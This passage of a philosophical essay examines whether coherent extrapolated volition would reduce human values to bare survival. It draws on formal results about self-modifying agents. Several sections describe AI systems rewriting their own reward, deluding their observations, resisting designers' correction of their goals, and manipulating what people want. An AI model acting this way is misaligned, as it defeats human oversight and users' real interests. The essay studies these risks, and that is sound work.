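But people don't have to adopt the rule, and learning the cause of a value doesn't by itself make anyone give it up. DanArmak, another participant, gave the example of people who know they worship one god because of how their parents raised them, and would have worshipped another if swapped at birth. Many go on worshipping just as strongly. Douglas Knight disagreed, at least about universalist religions such as Christianity. He thought this understanding does change people in those religions, but that few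 have it.

The effect of knowledge on religious faith may not generalize to other values. A believer who learns that upbringing alone explains her faith has some reason to doubt it. But her love for her brother doesn't depend on a comparable claim, so knowing that she would have loved someone else if she had been born next door is no evidence that she has made a mistake. Learning where values come from therefore threatens those that depend on contested beliefs much more than it threatens affection or the wish not to suffer.

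### When the thing valued doesn't exist

A wish may fail in a different way if it refers to something that doesn't exist. Suppose Ann wants her dead father's soul to be at peace, and Ben wants to remain the same unchanging self. If the best account of the world contains no souls or unchanging selves, it's unclear what could satisfy either wish.

The problem also arises for machines. An agent's ontology is the set of states or things it uses to describe the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent replaces its ontology but its goal still refers to the old one. For example, a machine's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum description in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell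 which states it should prefer, and it has to translate its goal before it can plan.

De Blanc tested a method of translation on a small example. A robot believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four positions are

U = (0, 0, 0, 1).

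The robot then discovers that there are five positions. The method looks for a map φ that takes each new position to a probability distribution over the old ones. It chooses the map so that each model predicts the effects of the robot's moves, and what the robot will see, about as well as possible by way of the other. The new utility of a position s is then

U′(s) = Σ U(t) φ(t given s), adding over the old positions t.

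A program searched for good maps from random starting points and found several. The best of ten runs matched the new right end with the old right end, which gives

U′ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

So the robot should still stand at the right end. The new middle position had no clear counterpart, and the map divided it almost equally between the two old middle positions. If the robot had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given it U′ = (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). It would still have had a goal, though a vaguer one at the middle position.

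De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also works partly because the two corridors are so similar, and a world with souls may differ much more from a world without them. Still, the example suggests looking at what the soul was supposed to explain in the old picture: why Ann's father laughed, remembered her and could be hurt. In the new picture his brain explains those things, so the wish not to hurt people's souls can become a wish not to hurt people. Nothing in the new picture corresponds to his peace after death, and that part of what she wanted may be lost.

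Humans face the same task, as de Blanc noted and Wei Dai argued at more length in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. Dai thought people would have to base their picture of the world on actual physics and translate their values into that picture, and that nobody has much idea how to do this. One commenter was unconvinced, because learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it harder to eat them.

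The apple is an easy case, because a suitable arrangement of atoms does everything the apple was supposed to do. Dai was thinking of harder cases, including pleasure, pain and selfishness. If no physical description settles which processes are painful, "prevent pain" might be indefinite in some cases, perhaps for some animals or machines, but it would still be definite for a child with a burned hand. "Humanity survives" also needs translating into physical terms, so it has no advantage here.

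According to *Ontological Crisis*, an overview page on LessWrong, an AI that failed to translate its goals could in the worst case threaten human existence if it kept using the old ones, but would pose no threat if it lost all ability to understand the world. In the second case, CEV would produce no output, but only because the machine had broken down, so the lack of output would not be evidence about whether people still wanted anything.

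### Restating the value

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky answers that people can keep a value while changing their account of it. He was discussing moral rightness, which people often imagine as an invisible label attached to good actions. No such label appears in physics. Yudkowsky thinks people who conclude from this that nothing matters are treating a missing label as a label marked zero.

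He proposes that "right" refers to a huge computation that people carry out but cannot write down. It includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives and whether anyone has been treated unjustly. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Someone who used to think happiness mattered because of a label can therefore keep caring about happiness for the same reasons as before.

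This account also gives a reason to doubt that all other values reduce to survival. Yudkowsky points out that for any part of morality, we can imagine another part that would override it. For example, he wouldn't think it right to drag a child off the train tracks if doing so made everyone on Earth unable to love. People may simply be weighing many values against each other in such cases, so the cases don't show that one hidden standard lies behind all the others.

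Restating values in new terms becomes a problem if people do it too freely. A commenter under *Which values are stable under ontology* argued that when people learned that they are collections of atoms and not immortal souls, they redefined what they valued and went on valuing each other. The commenter then suggested that real values are fully robust to such changes, or perhaps that being robust is what makes something a value. The history is a good reply to the claim that new knowledge must destroy old values. But defining values as robust makes the reply true whatever happens, since we could say that Ann had never really valued other people if she stopped caring about them.

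Wei Dai raised a deeper objection to Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky identifies what is right with what a person would believe after hearing all the arguments, as far as that extrapolation is coherent. Dai thought the extrapolation might not be coherent at all, in which case "right" would refer to nothing. He didn't conclude that nothing matters, because he argued that the correct answer must be at least as good as his present preferences, and "nothing" is worse. On this view, an empty result would be a reason to reject the extrapolation and keep the values people already have.

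### Curiosity and the adviser

Alexander Kruel's *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that some values depend on ignorance. Curiosity is the clearest case, since a person who knew everything would have nothing left to find out. If the machine consulted such a person, it might conclude that discovery was worthless.

One reply to Kruel was that the machine should ask the improved self what the present self should have, not what the improved self wants for itself. An extrapolated Fred who knows all of mathematics might want the present Fred to have the pleasure of learning it, just as you might recommend a film to a friend even though you have no wish to see it again.

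The philosopher Peter Railton had used the same device in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie would want the sick Lonnie to drink clear fluids. What he wants for himself is no guide, because he isn't thirsty.

This deals with boredom, but it assumes the adviser still cares about the person being advised. An adviser who regarded ordinary human life in the way Sobel feared might not recommend anything good. The reply to Kruel therefore works only if the adviser's goodwill survives the gain in knowledge, even if curiosity doesn't.

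Kruel answered that the machine would spoil discovery simply by existing. There would be little point in a Nobel prize for economics if humanity could have learned all of economics by asking. Any remaining problem would be one that people had chosen to solve the slow way. Others thought this mattered less than he supposed. Sport and games consist of artificial problems, and people enjoy reading about dangerous times they wouldn't want to live in. If people minded having an oracle, a machine that served them could refuse their questions or make sure no oracle was available. Another participant suspected that this might come too late, because people would already have lost the chance to face problems that nobody could have removed.

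Kruel may be right that something would be lost. But it would be a loss only because people care about finding things out for themselves, which means they value something besides survival.

Kruel also suggested that learning to reason better can remove a goal. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Someone who naturally cooperates might study game theory and start to betray. A commenter replied that game theory could properly change this person's choice only by showing him a better way to get what he already wanted. If he had cooperated because he didn't want to exploit the other player, he would have no reason to stop. A bad argument might still persuade him to betray, which is a danger for any extrapolation that relies on people hearing many arguments.

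### The order of the arguments

In a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's moral theory, Marcello Herreshoff raised the danger that a person might come to trust different arguments depending on which they heard first, or even on their mood at the time, and that small differences could then grow. Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 orders, and nobody has shown that all or most of those orders would lead to the same values.

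Suppose Ann hears and accepts a strong argument for putting her family first, then dismisses an argument for treating strangers equally as something cold-hearted people say. If she had heard the argument about strangers first, she might have accepted it and dismissed the one about family as an excuse for selfishness. The order of the arguments could therefore determine which morality she ends up with, and neither morality contains a factual error that more information would correct.

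Yudkowsky replied with CEV's usual rule, that the machine should act only where there is coherence. If every order leaves Ann opposed to torture, the machine can act on that and leave the question about her family open. But how much the rule permits depends on how much the endpoints have in common, and Herreshoff doubted that they would share much.

A LessWrong user called orthonormal gave a different reply, using a thought experiment in which a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano live together in comfort and discuss what the machine should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different versions of this group might choose quite different plans. But orthonormal would be happy with a plan drawn at random from these versions, and would certainly consider it better than filling the world with paperclips. If that's right, an extrapolation can have many possible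 results with hardly any bad ones, though accepting this means giving up the hope that the result is the one thing humanity wanted.

In the example, both possible Anns care strongly about people and disagree only about whom to put first. Herreshoff's objection doesn't imply that any possible Ann would want little.

### Seven Armstrongs

A series of revisions can also go wrong when each of them seems reasonable. Armstrong imagined the following sequence of selves in his essay on being "CEVed to death":

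1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more than he does.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and increases his concern for animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to value humans more than animals, so he extends equal concern to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear boundary. He increases his concern for all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds that the boundary of life is also unclear, because of things like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
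6. Armstrong 6 reflects that the right observer could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

The first Armstrong would be appalled by the last. Each self in a chain can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. As a rough illustration, suppose that each revision preserves 95 percent of the previous self's judgments, and that the changes are independent and never reverse. About 74 percent of the original judgments would remain after six revisions, and only about 8 percent after fifty.

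Some of the steps are plainly bad reasoning. As commenters pointed out, a boundary can be vague without being irrelevant, so Armstrong 4 could try to work out how sentient different creatures are. Armstrong 5 decides to value worthwhile things, which amounts to valuing whatever is valuable. The people in CEV are supposed to think better than we do, so they ought to notice such mistakes. But Armstrong claimed only that this sort of drift is possible, and said that it could go in other directions, including towards complete indifference. Of these outcomes, only complete indifference would be empty, and he gave no steps that lead to it.

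He responded that he'd want his initial values to dominate when the conflict was large. One commenter proposed treating each change of values as an action with consequences. Before making a change, the machine would predict every later change it would lead to, and wouldn't make it if the present person found the outcome objectionable. This would stop Armstrong 1 from starting down the path. It would also stop a path that ended in wanting nothing, if the person now wants something.

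The same commenter saw the drawback that a convinced racist would reject any path that ended with his not being a racist, so he could never improve. Another reader was reminded of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to grant rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man correctly predicts where the reasoning leads, but he is wrong to be horrified by it.

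Compromises don't fully avoid this. The machine could allow only two or three revisions at a time, but that number is arbitrary. It could let the first and last selves argue and accept the last only if the first is persuaded. But it would then have to distinguish persuasion from hypnosis or clever manipulation, and the two selves may disagree about what counts as manipulation. A strict veto by the present self would protect its mistakes along with its values, but nothing rules out Armstrong 7 if there is no veto.

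### Choosing how to idealize

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) puts these difficulties in a more general form. Carlsmith considers the view that what has value for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may give different results. You could add facts first or reasoning ability first, and allow a year or a million years of reflection. Carlsmith argues that there may be no fact about the person or the world that makes one of these procedures the correct one.

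Asking Ann to choose how to reflect doesn't help much. Her present preference may be ill-informed, so she might want an improved version of herself to choose, but then she needs a procedure for producing that version. She could look for a procedure whose final result endorses it, but several may pass that test, and a cult might too if its members all end up approving of how they joined. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to decide what to value and whom to trust. They can take advice from idealized selves without treating them as the final authority.

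Even if extrapolated values converged perfectly, the result might come mainly from the procedure rather than from the values it started with. In a comment on cousin_it's post, the user Vaniver asked why the machine would need Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee as inputs if all three produced similar results. But good reasoning can also lead people from many different starting points to a few satisfactory answers, so convergence alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

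It may be impossible to tell from the result whether the extrapolation is correct, either. A participant in the same discussion imagined an AI announcing that people, given enough time to consider their footwear, would want to wear watermelons on their feet. This could be a surprising truth about humanity or a bug in the program. If the programmers reject it because it sounds absurd, they are using their present values to judge the extrapolation.

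A machine faced with several acceptable procedures could act only on what they had in common. Write V(P, e) for what person P would want under procedure e, and let

S(P) = the intersection of V(P, e) over all procedures e that the machine has to consider.

This means that if extrapolation can produce many results, S may be empty even for one person. Adding a procedure can never enlarge S, just as adding a person can never enlarge gRR's intersection. Suppose that under one procedure Ann wants to live, to be free of pain and to keep a garden, and under another she wants to live, to be free of pain and to study the stars. S then contains life and freedom from pain. If the machine also has to consider the procedure that produced Armstrong 7, S loses both. S would contain survival alone only if at least one procedure removed her objection to pain and none removed her wish to live.

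## Whether values that can be edited still guide anything

If people can edit their desires, CEV could end up giving no guidance beyond keeping them alive, even if everyone kept thousands of wishes. Disagreement and new knowledge could have that effect only by removing wishes. Suppose Ann wants a garden and the machine can offer her only a car park. If she can rewrite her desires, she can come to love car parks, and then she has what she wants. She could do the same with a cellar or a desert. Since she can be content in any world, the aim of satisfying her gives no reason to choose one world over another, except that she must be alive to be content.

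This is the strongest argument that only survival would remain. It works even if people agree about everything, and unlike the other steps of the objection, it explains why survival in particular would be left. It also leads to the most alarming kind of empty goal, one that any surviving world meets equally well.

### How the world drops out of the sum

Suppose that under plan p humanity survives with probability s(p), and that if it survives, the resulting world is w(p). Write U(w, d) for how well world w satisfies people who have desires d, on a scale from 0 to M. Extinction scores 0. Editing is free if, for every world with people in it, they can adopt some set of desires which that world satisfies completely:

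max over d of U(w, d) = M.

The future-value rule judges a future by the values its inhabitants will then have. If they will have fitted their desires to their world, the value of a plan is

F(p) = s(p) × M.

M is the same for every plan, so this ranks plans by the chance of survival and nothing else. The present-value rule judges a future by the values people held before the change. Call those d₀. Then

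P(p) = s(p) × U(w(p), d₀),

and it still matters what the world is like.

Take M = 10 and two plans. Plan A leads to a free and varied world, and plan B puts everyone in well-guarded bunkers.

| Plan | Chance of survival | Worth by today's values | Future-value rule | Present-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.95 | 2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

The future-value rule selects the bunkers, and would do so even if they raised the chance of survival only from 0.90 to 0.901. The present-value rule would reject them even if they made survival certain, because they would then be worth only 2.

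The derivation requires people to be able to edit their values almost completely. Suppose they can close a fraction k of the gap between what a world is worth to them now and M. Under the future-value rule, plan A is then worth 0.90 × (8 + 2k) and plan B is worth 0.95 × (2 + 8k), so B wins only if k is above about 0.91. People who could make themselves mostly like the bunkers would still be better off with A. But the threshold depends on how much the two plans' chances of survival differ. If A's chance were only 0.50, B would win once k passed about 0.32.

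The sum also treats humanity's satisfaction as a single number. A machine that added up satisfaction over people and years would aim for as many contented people as possible for as long as possible. That goal requires more than bare survival but, like bare survival, leaves open how those people live.

### "Do what I want"

Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes a machine that goes wrong in this way. Its programmers try to give it the principle "Do what I want", but their utility function multiplies the strength of a desire by the amount of the thing desired. If the programmer wants X weakly, with strength 1, and there are 20 units of X, the machine scores 20. If the programmer wants Y more strongly, with strength 2, and there are 30 units of Y, it scores 60. So if X is hard to get, the machine changes the programmer to want Y, which might be iron atoms, and makes many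 of them.

Capping the score doesn't solve the problem. The machine no longer gains by strengthening the desire, but it still gains by making the programmer want whatever it is most certain to supply. This matches the derivation, where only probability remains once satisfaction reaches its maximum. Forbidding the machine to change the programmer would also forbid it to talk to him, since conversation changes people. A narrower ban would give it a reason to look for loopholes.

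Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, the first is meant to calculate 2 + 3. The second is meant to calculate what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. Under the future-value rule with free editing, people's wants are like the second calculator, because any world is the right answer once people have come to want it.

One reader in effect proposed the present-value rule, under which the machine counts improvements in what the programmer gets but holds what he wants fixed. Another reader said they wouldn't mind being made blissful by iron atoms.

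Designers can adopt something close to the future-value rule without intending to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether AI systems should serve users' past, present or future preferences when those preferences change over time. It finds that common methods, including those behind recommender systems, most resemble objectives that reward the system for influencing what users want, or for stopping their wants from changing. A machine that learns its own values from people has a related problem. Armstrong explains in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) that its existing values can give it a motive to manipulate which values it learns next. He describes an "indifferent" agent that lacks this motive.

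### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) contains the closest formal parallel to the editing argument. It models an agent that, at each step, both acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor γ less than 1. The agent's designers want it to do well by the utility function it started with.

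Everitt and colleagues compare three ways such an agent might value its options. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future actions as if changing itself would not affect them. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but accounts for how changing itself would affect its actions.

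For the hedonistic agent, the best option is always to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. Its total value is then

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which nothing can beat, because no step can score more than 1. With γ = 0.9 the total is 10. Suppose the agent's task is to win at chess through a text interface, and it finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. It can set that function to a constant 1 and stop caring about chess. All it then needs is for nobody to change the function back.

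The ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself, so it has no reason to modify itself or to avoid a modification that damages it.

The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because a future self that is content with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by that function, at least in situations that actually arise. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some common assumptions, agents would not choose to change their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, his proof showed only that never changing is one of the optimal policies, while theirs covers all of them.

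Of the three agents, only the hedonistic one risks becoming what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about surviving to enjoy its rewards. The other two judge the future by their current utility function, so they gain nothing by replacing it with one that is easier to satisfy.

But the survival agent is only their worst case. They say the hedonistic agent might instead not care whether it is shut down, and they leave open when each outcome would occur. A utility function that gives 1 to every history also gives 1 to a history in which the agent is switched off, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. It becomes a survival agent only if we assume that its rewards stop when it is switched off.

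The derivation for humanity makes the same assumption when it scores extinction as 0. Without that assumption, people who could make themselves content with anything could make themselves content with the prospect of extinction, and their desires would no longer favor survival or anything else. So the argument that editing leaves only survival depends on a rule that a future without people has no value, and that rule doesn't come from people's desires.

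### Agents that can deceive themselves

Ring and Orseau reached the survival agent through a different argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agents can alter what they observe, using a "delusion box" that sits between them and the rest of the world. One kind of agent seeks a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that is part of its observations, so it will program the box to show a constant 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do this, at the latest, once its confidence that such a box exists passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects otherwise. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

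They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always gets a reward of 0, a value that, as before, someone had to choose. With the box set to 1, the agent gets full reward exactly when its code is intact. A survival agent, by definition, gets full utility under exactly that condition, so the two have the same utility function, and the best possible reward-seeker behaves just like an agent whose only task is to survive.

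A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants observations it couldn't have predicted, and a box it programmed itself can supply few of those. The agent tries to survive because it has to stay intelligent to learn, but survival alone doesn't give it the observations it wants. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

People seem to have many wants that resemble the knowledge-seeker's in this respect. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, so he would avoid any delusion that stopped him knowing how they were. He suggested that designers define an AI's utility by its model of the world instead of its observations, and worked through two simple examples in which such an agent doesn't delude itself.

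The desire editor is harder to stop than the delusion box, because Hibbard could edit away his concern for the dogs. But if he judges that edit by his present concern, he'll refuse it, because the dogs might then go hungry.

### From one agent to humanity

The arithmetic applies to humanity as well as to a single agent. If people will adapt their desires to whichever future they get, a machine that scores futures by those adapted desires becomes indifferent among the futures. Scoring by present desires prevents this in both cases.

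The formal model also differs from the human case in other ways. Its agents can change anything about themselves at any moment, while people find it hard even to stop wanting cigarettes. An agent alone in its world also has only itself to satisfy. If Ann edits herself to love living in her cellar, Ben may still hate the thought of her living there. For the parallel to hold, everyone would have to be able to edit their values freely, including what they want for one another.

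CEV also edits people only inside a calculation. The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because it will be more satisfied afterward. When the machine works out what Ann would want if she were more the person she wishes to be, the improved Ann is part of a prediction, so nobody gains satisfaction from making her easy to please. The calculation would make her easier to please only if something the real Ann wants led to that change. The danger is greater for a machine that keeps consulting living people while its own actions affect what they want.

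The theorem about realistic agents also doesn't guarantee that people would keep their values, because it assumes that the agent starts with one consistent utility function. People instead have conflicting desires, some of which they would like to lose.

An agent that judges every change by its present goal may sometimes have a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with the usual argument against doing so. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge a change to making thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it will normally keep its goal. But suppose its programmers are about to switch it off, and they don't trust its promise to look after them. If it visibly changes itself to care about them as well as about paperclips, they may let it run, and it may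 end up making more paperclips than if it had refused to change.

How much of its original goal a machine gives up depends on its competition. A machine far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need their trust, so it can keep its goal. Among thousands of equally powerful rivals that are barely surviving, each could gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of its original goal. Miller and colleagues think such rivals would converge on nearly the same utility function, which would be close to optimal for survival.

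The result would be bare survival, which nobody wanted at the start. A machine carrying out CEV would presumably be in the first position, so it would not face this pressure. People with editable minds might face it, though, if the machine only prevented extinction and left them to compete. Each group might give up its love of music or leisure for a small advantage, and people's present values would give the machine a reason to stop them.

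### How far values could move

The editing argument matters because human desires can shift a good deal, as they already do under the influence of upbringing, law, religion and advertising. A machine whose goal was to satisfy human values, whatever those turned out to be, could choose among many possible sets of values by choosing how to influence people. It could do this without altering its own goal, so the realistic agent's reluctance to rewrite its own utility function does not protect people from having their values changed.

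Today, extreme changes to people's values usually take terror, lies or addiction, which leave visible damage. A machine could reasonably discount values produced in those ways. Genetic engineering and brain implants could change values much more without harming anyone's reasoning or memory.

Suppose psychopathy were largely genetic and gene editing could prevent it. Most people would probably welcome the treatment. But psychopaths are among the people whose values the machine uses, and after a few generations there would be none left. The change might well be good, but it would change the standard later generations used to judge it. A long series of such changes, each popular at the time, might lead to people nobody alive today would recognise as human. Each generation would approve of its own values, much as each of the seven Armstrongs approved of the next.

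One remedy is to give the machine a fixed reference point for human values. It could use the values people held just before it was built, which are well documented, but those people would never have thought seriously about many of the choices their descendants face. It could estimate what people would want if it had never influenced them, but this is hardly possible once it affects everything around them. Or it could average people's values over several centuries, which would slow the drift without stopping it.

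A looser anchor would let values change but penalise distance from the starting point. Someone would have to decide how to measure that distance and how large to make the penalty, since too small a penalty would still let values drift far and too large a one would preserve the prejudices of the time. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would make the anchor less tied to one period, but would give more weight to beliefs from before modern science. The machine could instead predict many histories that differ slightly from ours, discard those that end in disaster, and aim for an outcome that people in most of the rest would approve of. This would help only as long as the histories remained different enough for those people's opinions to be independent. Another possible anchor is evolved human nature.

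Most of these are partial versions of the present-value rule, because they let people at one time restrict what people at a later time may become.

### Which rule CEV uses

Fred's plan to murder Steve seems at first to support the future-value rule. Yudkowsky would override the present Fred's decision because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. He compares this horror to Fred's regret on opening the wrong box. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would find the two kinds of regret equally easy to predict and respect.

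But the change in Fred begins with something he already wants. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and Yudkowsky supposes that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger even after he learned that such beings are a myth. The future-value rule would also allow a pill that let Fred kill Steve without regret, since he would be satisfied after taking it. CEV would rule out the pill because Fred wishes to hate less and has no wish to kill without regret.

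Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, being human, wish they were. The standard for improving people therefore comes from people as they are now, and the extrapolation has to climb, as he puts it, "from the foothills of your current self". For example, you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more, and then put the question again to the person who results. You can't begin by asking what definition you would choose if you were wiser, because that already assumes a definition.

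This order of steps blocks the derivation. First, people's present wishes about themselves determine an improved set of desires, d*. The machine then ranks plans by

R(p) = s(p) × U(w(p), d*).

In the future-value sum, people adopted different desires to suit each world after it arrived. Here d* is the same for every plan, so a plan's score still depends on the world it produces. Suppose people became kinder and valued plan A at 9 and the bunkers of plan B at 1. A would score 8.1 and B 0.95.

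Other passages in the 2004 essay give later generations more authority. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to look ahead for things people will come to value and that present choices threaten. He also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. He's certain that something in a good future would horrify us in the same way.

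Elsewhere he leans strongly towards giving present people the final say. He guesses that the bill of rights he expects people to add might bind all later generations, even if they change their minds. He says people now might dare to impose this because they would rather destroy themselves than allow certain things. If he is right, humanity's first decision might be that some outcomes are worse than extinction.

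The essay doesn't settle how often the machine should consult people again. Tom McCabe raised this in a comment on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Suppose outsiders reprogrammed everyone to enjoy both murdering and being murdered. A machine that had extrapolated humanity's wishes once, before the reprogramming, would keep preventing murder, while one that recalculated from people's current wishes might create more people to allow more murders. One reader thought the clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" seemed to imply recalculation. Another commenter answered that the machine would use the earlier morality to decide whether to undo the reprogramming. That seems closest to the reasoning about Fred, who also judges a proposed change before it happens.

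### Wants about wants

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the standard account of the structure that Fred's case relies on. People have desires, including desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that craving to move him to act, while a willing addict is glad to want it. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act a "wanton".

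If values can be edited freely, the future-value rule permits turning the unwilling addict into a willing one, which might be much easier than curing him. Afterwards he would approve of his craving, and he could have all the drug he wanted. His objection matters only if the values he holds before the edit count.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is just one more desire, with no clear claim to special authority. Unlimited editing makes this problem worse, since people could rewrite desires of every order. CEV gives some weight to both ordinary desires and desires about desires, but its clause about becoming the people we wish we were favours a person's settled aspirations over the urges they would like to lose. Someone who rejects that preference will also doubt CEV's verdict about Fred.

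A harder case is a person who sincerely wants to be content with anything. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people study ascetic philosophies for this purpose, and asked who would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. The reply was that such people change what they want as a means and keep their ultimate ends. That fits someone who takes the pill and still wants health and pleasure, but it fits less well with an ascetic who hopes to stop wanting pleasure.

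If everyone aspired to be fully content whatever happened, U(w, d*) would equal M for every world with people in it. Then R(p) would be s(p) × M, and the survival-only result would follow from people's present wishes, without the future-value rule. But this would require people to want to stop caring what happened to anyone, and ascetics usually seek indifference to their own comfort. A monk who needs almost nothing for himself may spend his days feeding the hungry.

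Some people may care only about feeling satisfied. Miller and colleagues say that if a machine rigs its own measure of success, its designers were probably wrong about its goal, and it was aiming for a high reading all along. Similarly, someone who would choose on reflection to be happy in the cellar may never have cared about gardens for their own sake. If so, the two rules agree for that person. Psychology experiments using stories about an "experience machine" offer some evidence about how common such people are.

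### Sour grapes

People already fit their desires to their circumstances, usually without meaning to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster took his title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is just the satisfaction of someone's desires, the fox loses nothing by going without, since he no longer wants the grapes. Elster thought this showed that satisfaction alone was a poor standard of justice. He called preferences like the fox's "adaptive" and distinguished them from character planning, in which a person deliberately cultivates certain desires. Adaptation happens without the person's awareness and tends to make them think less of what they can't have.

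Adaptive preferences cause trouble for the present-value rule too. A woman in a village where no girl has ever gone to school may not want an education. Her circumstances have, in a sense, already edited her desires without her consent. A machine that acted on those desires as they are would make her deprivation permanent. Under CEV, the machine would instead work out what she would want if she knew what education was like and knew she could have it.

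Some preferences that arose this way should still count. A runner who loses a leg and takes up swimming may come to love it, and may keep swimming after getting a good artificial leg. The fox, however, would presumably eat the grapes if someone handed them to him. The machine can therefore check whether a preference would last if the lost option came back.

### Whether present values freeze today's mistakes

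The property that stops the realistic agent from becoming a survival agent also makes it hard to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to change it. If they meant it to learn better values over time, it would have a reason to make itself stop learning, because learning would make it worse by its present values. Yudkowsky says he saw this problem at twenty and began looking for a goal system that people could keep correcting as it modified itself.

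Applied to humanity, this becomes the objection that the present-value rule would preserve every current injustice. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to go far enough to reveal which ordinary practices people will one day regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery. A strict present-value rule might never reveal these practices, which he suggests could include keeping chimpanzees in cages, or even sending children to school.

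His answer in *Morality as Fixed Computation* is that a question stays fixed while the answers to it can change. The question is the huge computation that he takes "right" to refer to. Arguments can change even what a person values for its own sake, provided the changes grow out of that starting point. A slaveholder who cares about suffering but has persuaded himself that slaves hardly feel it is giving a wrong answer to his own question, and he can be corrected without replacing the question.

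The philosopher Toby Ord asked where the question comes from when people ask what they should do. The question might be what a person would care about after hearing the best arguments. But if those arguments change the person's preferences, it's unclear whether the person meant something different by "should" beforehand or was mistaken. The answer affects how much change in preferences CEV can permit and still be said to act on the wishes of people alive today.

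The survival-only result doesn't depend on settling this, because it requires values to change to fit what people can get. The slaveholder who changes his mind comes to prefer a world without slaves, and still prefers it however cheap slaves become. Ann comes to love car parks only because a car park was what she could get. If the machine offered her the garden and the car park on equal terms before the edit, she'd take the garden. It can respect that choice and still let her learn that she was wrong about slavery or even about gardens.

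## Whether bare survival is a stable or definite goal

If agreement, knowledge and self-editing removed every wish except that humanity survive, the machine would still have to work out what counts as humanity surviving. People seldom ask this, because human bodies, minds and ways of life have always existed together. But a machine looking for the safest way to ensure survival might have a reason to separate them.

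### What would count as humanity surviving

In one possible future, everybody is dead, but probes in the asteroid belt carry human genomes and the equipment to grow people from them. In another, billions of people lie in cold storage, alive but unconscious, and nobody will ever wake them. In a third, no human bodies remain, but computers run billions of minds copied from scans of human brains, and these minds still work, quarrel and fall in love. In a fourth, parents have altered their children a little in every generation for a million years, and their descendants share almost none of our feelings.

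If people kept asleep count as humanity, a machine whose only goal is humanity's survival would have good reason to keep everyone asleep, since sleeping people don't start wars or build rival machines. If stored genomes count, it could preserve those instead, using fewer resources.

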